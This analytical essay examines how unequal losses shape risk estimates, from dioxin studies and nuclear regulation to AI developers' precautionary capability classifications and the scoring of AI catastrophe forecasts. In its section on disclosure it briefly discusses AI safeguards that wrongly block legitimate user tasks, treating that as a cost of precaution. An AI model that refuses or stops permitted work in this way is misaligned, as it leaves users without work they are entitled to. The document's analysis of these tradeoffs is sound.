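### Choices made before there is a probability

Stamenkovic (2024) writes that in recent decades philosophers of science have given values a growing influence on every phase of research. One reason is that scientists can make consequential errors long before they state a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that people who see only the final result cannot weigh those errors, so the scientists have to. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

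The researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference in cancer rates between dosed and undosed rats counts as an effect of the chemical. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. False alarms tend to lead to excessive regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects tend to lead to weak regulation, which harms public health. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

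Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 study of dioxin in rats by Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical. To decide which rats had cancer, pathologists have examined the study's slides of female rat livers at least three times, and they have counted different numbers of tumours. Kociba's team made the first count, and Robert Squire made the second for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980. In 1990 seven pathologists made the third at the request of the paper industry. They could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they took a majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

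A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally spread misclassifications evenly across the groups. In this study, though, the two higher doses had left visible signs of liver poisoning, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

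Toxicologists also have to use the data to predict the risk at doses smaller than the rats received. Kociba's rats had significantly more tumours at 10 and 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, but not at 1. Some toxicologists infer a threshold below which dioxin is harmless. Others assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so no dose is entirely safe. The study cannot show which view is right, because each group had only about 50 rats. If the lowest dose caused cancer in one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance of no extra cancers in a group of 50.

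Some of these choices arise only because the researchers turn a degree of belief into a yes or a no. Suppose 10 of 50 slides clearly show cancer, 30 clearly do not, and 10 are borderline. Counting the borderline slides as harmless gives a cancer rate of 20%, and counting them as cancerous gives 40%. A pathologist who gives each borderline slide a 50% chance of being cancerous would report an expected rate of 30% without deciding which error is worse. Similarly, the seven pathologists could have published their votes, and a forecaster could give the results of both dose models along with the probability she assigns to each.

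But a later forecaster usually has the published counts and not the slides. If the pathologists called every borderline case cancerous to be safe, their caution is now part of her evidence, and she may not know it. She can report her belief of 2% without adjusting it, and the number can still reflect other people's loss adjustments. Researchers also can't pursue every doubt, so somebody has to decide which measurements to discard, which models are worth running and when to stop.

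An assessor must weigh the losses to decide when to stop investigating, but this need not distort her estimate. Suppose that further tests would show her whether the risk of an incident is really 0.5% or 3.5%, and she thinks the two equally likely. Without the tests, One takes the precaution at a cost of 1. With them, One could skip it if the risk turned out to be 0.5%, and One's expected cost would fall to 0.75. The tests are therefore worth up to 0.25 to One, but nothing to Two, who would skip the precaution either way. If One had a hundred times as much at stake, they would be worth up to 25. High stakes can justify a longer investigation, but until she runs the tests, her probability is 2% whatever the stakes.

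When an expert can publish a numerical probability, Rudner's assumption that she must accept or reject the hypothesis does not hold for her final report. His claim that the losses determine how much evidence is enough still holds, but it applies to the reader's decision. His conclusion still applies to earlier steps where researchers have to classify, discard or stop. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the ideal of value-free science as a matter of degree, so that scientists should avoid significant value judgments "as much as possible" in genuinely scientific choices. Douglas's examples do not refute that version. MacGillivray (2019) similarly wants analysts to put value judgments into a structured decision analysis rather than embed them informally in the risk assessment.

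### Assessment and management as separate tasks

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a similar division of labour to regulators. It said agencies should maintain a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and managing it (deciding what to do about it). This was the first of the Council's three main recommendations, according to a review of federal practice by the Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University.

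The Council wanted a conceptual distinction and did not ask for assessors and managers to work in separate agencies. It recognised that assessors make policy judgments where the science does not settle a question, and it wanted agencies to distinguish these judgments openly from the economic and political reasons for choosing a regulation.

Critics on both sides think that agencies failed to separate assessment from management. The Mercatus Center complains that assessments contain implied management choices that science can inform but cannot determine, and that these distort estimates of what a regulation would achieve. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, calls the separation a façade in which scientists and policy makers pretend that they can confine all thought of consequences to the management side. Reasonable scientists can nearly always defend more than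 one method or interpretation, so a party that wants a particular policy can usually find a qualified expert to make a technical case for it. Douglas argues in *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* that regulators should change the process to accommodate value-laden science.

These critics disagree about the remedy, but they all describe value judgments that the people affected cannot see. A pathologist's rule for borderline slides is easier to challenge if she has written it down, whether or not one thinks she should have considered public health.

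### Cautious estimates of cancer risk

In US cancer regulation, agencies have often built caution into the estimate itself by using an upper bound on the risk where a forecaster would use the mean. In a 1991 critique, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the true risk was just as likely to be as small as the corresponding lower bound, which might be zero, and that the estimates assumed seventy years of continuous exposure. It argued that such assumptions mixed policy judgments with the science.

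Nichols and Zeckhauser made the best-known criticism in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). They describe an agency with two sets of assumptions, one implying 1 case of cancer per 100,000 people and the other 1 per 10,000. Most agencies, they write, would use the higher figure even if it were much less likely to be right.

This can harm the people whom the agency wants to protect. Suppose the higher figure has a 10% chance of being right and the lower one a 90% chance. The mean risk is then 1.9 cases per 100,000, but the agency's cautious figure is 10. A second chemical, which scientists understand well, causes 5 cases per 100,000. If a million people are exposed to each chemical and the agency can afford to control only one, it will choose the first if it relies on its own figures. It then prevents 19 expected cases when it could have prevented 50. Adding the same caution to every estimate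 would preserve their order, but this kind of caution adds most to the risks that scientists understand least, and it adds even more when an assessor chooses several inputs cautiously.

In Discover Magazine's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defended regulators against the charge from Congress that risk experts were overcautious. Three arguments for conservative assumptions deserve an answer, though none clearly supports publishing an upper bound as if it were the expected risk.

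One is that the most plausible assumptions can give too low an estimate. In the example above, they give 1 case per 100,000, only about half the mean. This is a good reason to reject an estimate based only on the most likely scenario, but it supports using the mean instead.

Assessors may also have overlooked something, such as people who are unusually sensitive to a chemical or who absorb it from several sources. If so, the expected risk is higher, and an assessor should raise her estimate. She would have to do so even if cancer were a trivial illness, because she would be correcting her belief about the risk, not allowing for how bad the loss would be.

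The argument from delay is harder to dismiss. If an agency has to settle every scientific dispute before it acts, a manufacturer can postpone regulation by prolonging the dispute. A conservative default, such as assuming that no dose of a carcinogen is safe until someone shows otherwise, puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But the agency could apply the default to its decision and still publish its mean estimate. It could restrict a chemical while the doubt lasts, much as an AI developer can apply stricter safeguards to a model before it knows whether they are needed.

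### Realistic estimates in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose to apply caution at a different stage. Its engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates how likely each one is. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) set out the policy that these assessments should be as realistic as practicable when they support regulatory decisions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) describes the method as a tool for assessing a plant's strengths and weaknesses "in a realistic manner", and notes that the Commission had not revised the policy since 1995.

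This does not make nuclear regulation less cautious. The Commission wanted to use probabilistic assessments more, but only as far as current methods and data supported them, and as a complement to its older deterministic approach. Under that approach, regulators specify conditions that a plant must withstand and require safety margins and several layers of protection. An engineer can therefore give her most accurate estimate of a pump's failure rate, and the regulator can still require a second pump. If she inflated the rate to argue for the second pump, nobody could use her figure to work out how much that pump reduced the risk.

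The word "practicable" allows exceptions to the policy. Engineers who lack data on a rare failure may still use a cautious assumption, and a realistic aim does not guarantee an accurate estimate. But the Commission at least distinguished the aim of the estimate from the purpose of the margin, whereas a cancer estimate that is also meant to protect people has to serve both.

### The claim to have made the right mistake

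Forecasters sometimes mention the losses only after their forecasts turn out to be wrong. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political experts' predictions for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), some of them said that they had made "the right mistake". They argued, for example, that they had overrated a danger but that underrating it would have been worse. To allow for this defence, Tetlock recalculated the scores so that errors in the direction experts considered less serious counted for less. This helped the less accurate experts somewhat, but those who drew on many ideas still scored better than those who relied on one big theory.

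Such a correction can give a forecaster too much credit. Suppose that a threat occurs on 10 of 100 occasions. An alarmist gives it a 30% chance every time, and a colleague gives it 10%. The alarmist says that missing a threat is four times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

| Score | Alarmist (30%) | Colleague (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.090 |
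| Brier score with errors counted four times when the threat materialises | 0.277 | 0.333 |
| Loss of a reader for whom a miss is four times as bad | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Weighting the Brier score by outcome ranks the alarmist above the colleague, but a reader with the losses the alarmist assumes does better with the colleague's forecasts. For this reader, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 20%. The alarmist's forecasts lead the reader to take it every time, although the risk is only 10%.

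The defence has some merit when both forecasters are wrong. Suppose a third expert says 2% every time and a reader has a threshold of 5%. The reader loses an average of 0.095 by following this expert and 0.045 by following the alarmist, so overrating the threat was the better mistake. But the reader also loses 0.045 by following the colleague, so the exaggeration was no better for the reader than an accurate forecast.

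The alarmist should also have to state the ratio in advance, just as a grader should announce the scoring rule. An expert who chooses the ratio after the event can usually find one that excuses the error.

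## How AI developers allow for unequal losses in risk assessments

AI developers seldom publish probabilities, so they seldom have to defend one after the event. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. The card's main findings about dangerous uses are usually capability levels, such as "High", or verbal descriptions of risk, such as "low". Developers allow for unequal losses mostly when they decide which level to treat a model as having reached.

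### What the assessments report

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. Neither definition includes the probability that somebody will use the model in these ways.

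In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that developers' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than risks. Risk also depends on who the attackers are, whom they attack and how a capability leads to harm.

Verbal risk levels have a different problem, which is that readers can't tell what probability they mean. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic called the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, "low". Reader One, whose threshold is 1%, would take the precaution if "low" meant 2% but not if it meant 0.02%.

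Safety test results usually don't account for unequal losses either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or solely on the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

A model's failure rate on test prompts can differ from its failure rate in use, because users may seldom make such requests. For each kind of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share that a model answers by that kind's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 81% of requests in a category covering violence and extremism and 85% in one covering sexual content. Sexual requests were about seven times as common in a set of real conversations, so the formula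 gives about 15 answered requests per 10,000 for violence and 90 for sexual content. The paper instead reports roughly 115 and 12, which do not follow from its own inputs. The corrected figures still don't measure how much harm the answers cause.

More fundamentally, probabilities are also lacking because, as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation*, nobody can list all the harms that advanced AI might cause, so analysts do not know which events need probabilities. By contrast, a drug regulator who worries about liver damage already knows what harm to look for. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They modeled this proposal on a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

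This is a good argument against treating the combined probability of a few familiar scenarios as the whole risk, but a less convincing one against giving any probability. The assessor can define a serious incident by its damage, so that her estimate also covers causes nobody has thought of. She might attribute 1.2 percentage points of her 2% to scenarios she can describe and 0.8 to all others. The 0.8 would be little more than a guess, but leaving it out would mean assuming that those other scenarios add no risk.

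### Treating a model as if it had reached a level

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of High in biology and chemistry, but chose "a precautionary approach" and treated it as High. OpenAI used almost the same words about gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5, in that model's system card. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

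Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI also wrote that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model" could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Preparing before testing a model may be sensible, since some safeguards take longer to build than a test takes to run. But if a developer also classified every new model as High, readers would learn nothing about any one model from its classification.

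With GPT-6 Astra, the company's stated view changed over less than four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's statement about the Critical cyber level |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached it |
| 18 August | "Preliminary evidence" suggests that Astra may meet it |
| 1 September | OpenAI now believes that Astra meets it |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company had reached its August conclusion only the night before, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical. It still paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated testing and restricted access to networks and tools. The second statement comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*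 (2026). By the time of OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had gathered more evidence, run further tests and made Astra the first model it designated as Critical.

OpenAI gave no probability in any of these statements. "Cannot rule out" implies that the probability is not negligible, and a lack of "definitive evidence" implies that it is not close to 100%, which leaves most of the range between 0 and 100% possible.

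### Why a classification is not a probability

A developer that classifies a model as High as a precaution is making a decision under unequal losses. Let r be the probability that the model has reached High, C the cost of safeguards, and L the average loss from releasing a High model without them. If the safeguards work fully and models below High need none, the cost-loss model applies, and the developer minimizes its expected loss by using safeguards when r is greater than C/L.

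If r is 2%, a developer with Reader One's losses should therefore treat the model as High, while a developer with Reader Two's losses should not. The first developer would also classify the model as High if r were 90%, so a reader who knows that developer's losses can infer from the classification only that r is above 1%. A reader who doesn't know them can infer even less.

The probability of reaching a level is also different from the probability of an incident. Suppose the assessor's 2% is for a release without extra safeguards, and that a model below High would have a 1% chance of contributing to a serious incident. Very different beliefs about the model's capability then lead to the same 2%:

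| Chance that the model is High | Chance of an incident if it is | Chance if it is not | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

Safeguards make a developer's decision to treat a model as High an even weaker guide to how dangerous the model is in use. If they remove four-fifths of the risk, the chance of an incident falls from 2% to 0.4%. The model treated as High is then less dangerous in use than a model that is certainly below High but has no such safeguards, for which the chance is 1%.

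Journalists have described OpenAI's capability levels as if they measured risk. Fortune reported that OpenAI had classed ChatGPT agent as "high risk" for biological misuse, but the company had written "High capability". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", although OpenAI's threshold again measures capability. Someone who reads only the news could easily conclude that OpenAI thinks serious harm is likely.

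OpenAI stated openly that it was taking a precaution and lacked definitive evidence, so it did not cause this confusion by exaggerating its evidence. A developer can treat a model as High without misstating anything, unlike an assessor who believes the probability is 2% but reports 17%. The classification becomes misleading only when someone repeats it without the explanation.

### The case for precaution and the case for more disclosure

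Waiting for proof before applying safeguards could allow harm. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praises the ChatGPT agent classification as the kind of precaution that new technologies need. Given Reader One's losses, being 98% sure that a model is below High is not enough to skip the safeguards.

Better evidence can also cost more than the safeguards. Researchers can test whether a model helps novices by running an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues note that such studies take many resources, apply only to the model tested and soon become obsolete. If a developer with One's costs believes that r is 10%, a study that settled the question would be worth at most 0.9, because it would have a 90% chance of saving the cost of safeguards. If the study costs more than that, the developer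 should install the safeguards without running it.

But safeguards have drawbacks for other people. Axios reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. They could then slow or stop a user's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action, but for software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. Restricting access may also leave defenders less safe, because those without access cannot use the model to find their own flaws. According to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was not a good strategy to "keep powerful models to a chosen few". All these drawbacks belong in C, and if they are large, the developer should require a higher r before acting.

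Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI struck the right balance, because it published neither r nor the losses it had in mind. A reader who thinks the precaution is excessive may believe the model is less capable than OpenAI thinks it is, or may consider blocked work a greater loss than OpenAI does. More tests could help settle the first disagreement but not the second.

The classification is also hard to check afterwards. If OpenAI had given r as 30% for ten models and later evidence showed that three had reached High, that would lend some support to its estimates. Labelling all ten "High as a precaution" would be compatible with any number of them having reached High, from none to all. Safeguards make checking harder still, since an absence of incidents could mean that they worked or that the model was never dangerous. OpenAI did eventually announce a firmer view for Astra, but it was then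 judging its own forecast.

Even the decision can be hard to verify. *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 post examining that model's evaluations and safeguards, criticizes OpenAI for not stating whether it had implemented the security controls it requires for High models. The post also argues that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

These complaints concern disclosure and do not show that the precautions were mistaken. OpenAI could have taken the same precautions and also published a rough range for r. It may not have had one, since people in a company can agree that a risk is too large to ignore without agreeing on a number. In that case, "as a precaution" describes a judgement that nobody has yet separated into a belief and a loss.

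### A quantitative risk model, step by step

Some researchers do try to quantify the harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI and its partner institutions, presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. One model covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals break in through software exposed to the internet, steal and encrypt data, and demand payment.

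**The scenario.** The researchers defined each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. They then divided the annual loss into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. With invented numbers, 50 groups making 20 attempts each, a 4% success rate and damage of $100,000 would give

50 × 20 × 0.04 × $100,000 = $4 million a year.

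To estimate the success rate, they divided an attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities of success, each conditional on success at the previous step.

For the baseline, the team estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using past incidents, case studies and reviews by specialists. To test the review process, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a few numbers.

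The researchers had no direct data on how much a given AI model would help criminals, so they used two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. They asked experts to suppose that a certain task was the hardest an AI could solve, and then to estimate each factor for attackers using that AI. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and made a second set of estimates.

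For this one scenario, each expert had to make 50 such estimates. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

**The distributions.** The researchers turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used one whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6,

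where a and b are its lower and upper limits and m is the most likely value. If the limits are 1 and 15 and the most likely value is 2, the mean is 4. The result is twice the expert's best guess, but nobody has added a safety margin. High values are simply further from the best guess than low ones, and an expected loss has to include them.

A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculated the annual loss. It repeated this many times to produce a distribution of expected annual losses in dollars, which the researchers compared with the baseline. For ransomware against small businesses, the mean increase lay above the middle half of the human experts' distribution, so a minority of very high values strongly influenced the mean. For example, if eight experts thought AI would double the loss and a ninth thought AI would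 multiply it by 20, the mean increase would be fourfold.

The team also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts, and used the model's estimates where there was no human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Current AI raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

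### Where caution enters the model

This method treats the harm from an attack as a separate factor from its probability. A more harmful attack therefore raises the expected loss without anyone having to raise its probability. But the researchers made assumptions that could push the result up or down. They disclosed all of these assumptions, but not how much each one affects the result.

| Assumption | Likely effect on the estimated loss |
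|---|---|
| Attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities | Raises it where safeguards work |
| The set includes only scenarios where the researchers expected AI to help | Raises the average increase across scenarios |
| Attackers have no routes to success outside the model | Lowers it |
| A higher chance of success does not go along with more attackers | Lowers it |
| Tests reveal everything the AI can do | Lowers it |
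| Distributions cover uncertainty about averages, not extreme single attacks | Lowers it if losses have a fat tail |
| Simulated experts can stand in for human ones | Probably lowers it |

The clearest cautious assumption is that attackers have complete access to the model. This is reasonable if anyone can download the model's weights, or if attackers can get round the safeguards on a closed model. For a well-protected model, however, the result is an estimate of the losses if the safeguards failed. Suppose that estimate is an extra $100 million a year, but only a tenth of attackers can get past the safeguards. If losses are proportional to access, the expected extra loss is $10 million a year. The $100 million figure is correct for the case where the safeguards fail, but a reader who takes it for a forecast will overestimate the expected loss by a factor of ten.

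Several other assumptions lower the estimate. Risk modellers often add a "leak" term for causes they have left out, much as the assessor reserved 0.8 percentage points of her 2%, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also did not model the chance that tests miss some of an AI's abilities, which they expect would outweigh every other parameter. It is therefore hard to tell whether the final figure is too high or too low, and one pessimistic assumption does not make it an upper bound.

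The experts could also have raised their estimates out of caution. They knew how damaging the attacks were when they estimated the probabilities, so the severity effect might have influenced them. If an expert raised each of the four factors by 25% to be safe, the expected loss would rise by 144% because the factors are multiplied, and the calculation would include this padding as if it were part of the expert's belief. The researchers asked for written reasons and held a discussion, which gave them some chance of noticing the padding, but they did not test for it.

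### Safety margins in acceptance criteria

A developer can make the rule for accepting a risk more cautious without changing the estimate of that risk. Standard risk management already separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an organisation chooses its criteria when it plans the assessment, analyses how likely and how severe the harm would be, and then evaluates whether the risk meets the criteria.

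The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, follows the same order. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They then judge whether the risk is acceptable, adding a safety margin to their acceptance criteria rather than to the estimate. The margin must allow for uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards, including the possibility that tests did not reveal everything the model can do.

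Some of these doubts may also belong in the estimate. Suppose a model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompting has usually added 10 points in the past. The assessor's best estimate is then 60%, however harmful hacking might be. If the company begins to worry at 80%, it might require safeguards once the estimate reaches 70%, to allow for the remaining doubt. Counting the expected 10 points again in the margin would make the rule stricter than the company intended.

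The Code lets companies define their risk tiers by capability, so the margin may be a gap between test scores, as here, rather than between probabilities. Readers can see this margin if the company publishes the score, the level it considers worrying and the level at which it acts. If it publishes only "High", readers cannot tell whether the model scored 70% or 95%.

Safety margins in both the limit and the estimate can also multiply. Suppose a regulator would tolerate an expected loss of $100 million a year but sets the limit at $50 million to be safe. A model with an expected loss of $40 million would pass. But if the modellers have doubled their estimate to $80 million, also to be safe, the model would fail. The effective limit on the expected loss is then $25 million, a fourfold margin that neither the regulator nor the modellers chose.

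## Scoring forecasts of rare AI catastrophes

A limit on expected loss is useful only if somebody can estimate how likely the loss is. Published probabilities for the worst outcomes of AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Track records would normally help settle such a disagreement, but nobody has a track record on AI catastrophes, and weighting scores by loss cannot make up for that.

### The published estimates

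The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI in April and May 2023. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned side had eleven experts.

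| Forecasters | Outcome by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | 0.10% at first, 0.12% at the end |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or lasting collapse | 25% at first, 20% at the end |

The two studies asked about different events. The second also counted a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people survive or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. This broader definition cannot explain a lower estimate, because a broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one it includes. The sceptics' 0.10% came from a different and much smaller group, so it does not mean that superforecasters had become less worried. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*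 (Lohn, 2026) relies on the figures from both studies, but at one point describes the 25% as a probability of extinction.

Estimates also varied within the groups. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Eight weeks of reading and discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. The two groups were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of severe outcomes, such as the loss of half the population. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much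 of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could do such harm and whether the harm would extend to extinction.

### How many outcomes a score needs

Suppose a grader has many independent questions about rare events, each with a true probability of 1%. Forecaster A always says 1% and Forecaster B always says 0.1%. How many questions must resolve before A's better forecasts show up in the scores?

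If nothing happens, A's Brier score is 0.0001 and B's is 0.000001, so B gains 0.000099. If the event happens, A scores 0.9801 and B scores 0.998001, so A gains 0.017901. A's average lead per question is therefore

0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081.

The lead on any one question takes one of two values that are 0.018 apart. Its standard deviation is

0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00179.

After n questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.00179/√n. The expected lead equals two standard errors when

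n = (2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000.

At that point A has about a 98% chance of being ahead. The same steps work for the log score and for the loss of a reader with a threshold of 0.5%, who would take the precaution given A's forecast but not B's. The last column assumes the true probability is 0.1%, so B is right and the lead is B's.

| Score | A's average lead | Standard deviation | Questions needed if 1% is right | Questions needed if 0.1% is right |
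|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.00179 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Log | 0.0141 | 0.230 | 1,100 | 470 |
| Threshold loss at 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0995 | 1,600 | 250 |

The log score seems the most efficient if A is right, but it is the least efficient if B is right. This is because all three scores use the same evidence, the number of events that happened, and changing the score only moves the break-even point towards one forecaster or the other. A wins on the Brier score if the events happen on more than 0.55% of the questions, on the log score if they happen on more than 0.39%, and on the threshold loss if they happen on more than 0.5%.

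Making the losses larger does not help either. If the grader multiplies the threshold loss by a billion to reflect the harm of a catastrophe, A's lead and its standard error both grow a billionfold, so A still needs 1,600 questions, over which the grader should expect about 16 catastrophes.

Seismologists face this problem even with thousands of cases. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines forecasts for 2,000 to 20,000 bins, each with a 0.1% chance of an event. It recommends checking, before looking at the observations, whether the expected amount of data would be enough to distinguish the forecasts.

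Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at far larger numbers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster has the better log score, and a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "empirically undetectable".

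These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the outcomes affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, the expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 160,000 questions for the log score and 120,000 for the Brier score. Their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, so a grader who asked only those questions would need about 1,600 for the log score and 1,200 for the Brier score. Overestimation can also become clear after fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 independent events and none happens, either her forecasts were too high or something with a probability of 0.7% occurred. Overestimated tail risks can be detected this way in principle, but nobody has 500 independent questions about AI catastrophes.

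### Extinction, prevention and shared causes

A forecaster can receive a score for an extinction forecast only if the deadline passes without extinction, because otherwise nobody is left to give or receive one. She therefore gets her best score by reporting 0%, whatever she believes. Similarly, a board that checks forecasts only after incidents rewards forecasters for reporting 100%.

A grader could avoid waiting until 2100 by asking forecasters when they expect the event. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies how to score such forecasts when observation stops at a fixed date and some events have not happened yet. Years without a catastrophe then count as evidence, but only weakly. If the concerned group's 20% is spread over the 77 years from 2023 at a constant annual rate, the chance of reaching 2030 without a catastrophe is 98%. With the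 sceptics' 0.12%, it is 99.99%. Someone who thought in 2023 that the two groups were equally likely to be right should be about 50.5% confident in the sceptics after seven years without a catastrophe.

A forecast can also help to prevent the event. Suppose the assessor warns of a 10% risk, and a government responds with measures that reduce it to 1%. If no catastrophe follows, a grader who ignores the measures will mark her down even though 10% was correct when she made the forecast. She could instead give two forecasts, 10% without the measures and 1% with them, but only the one whose condition is met can be scored.

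Such conditional forecasts are easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government mandates them than if it doesn't, because a government is more likely to mandate masks in a bad pandemic. Similarly, she might give a higher probability of an AI catastrophe if governments halt development, because they would probably do so only after alarming events. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

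The sample-size calculation also assumed independent questions. Questions about different AI models share causes, since developers use similar methods and attackers can reuse a technique. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, n questions carry as much information about the average lead as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 2,000 questions are worth about 95, and no number of them is ever worth more than 100.

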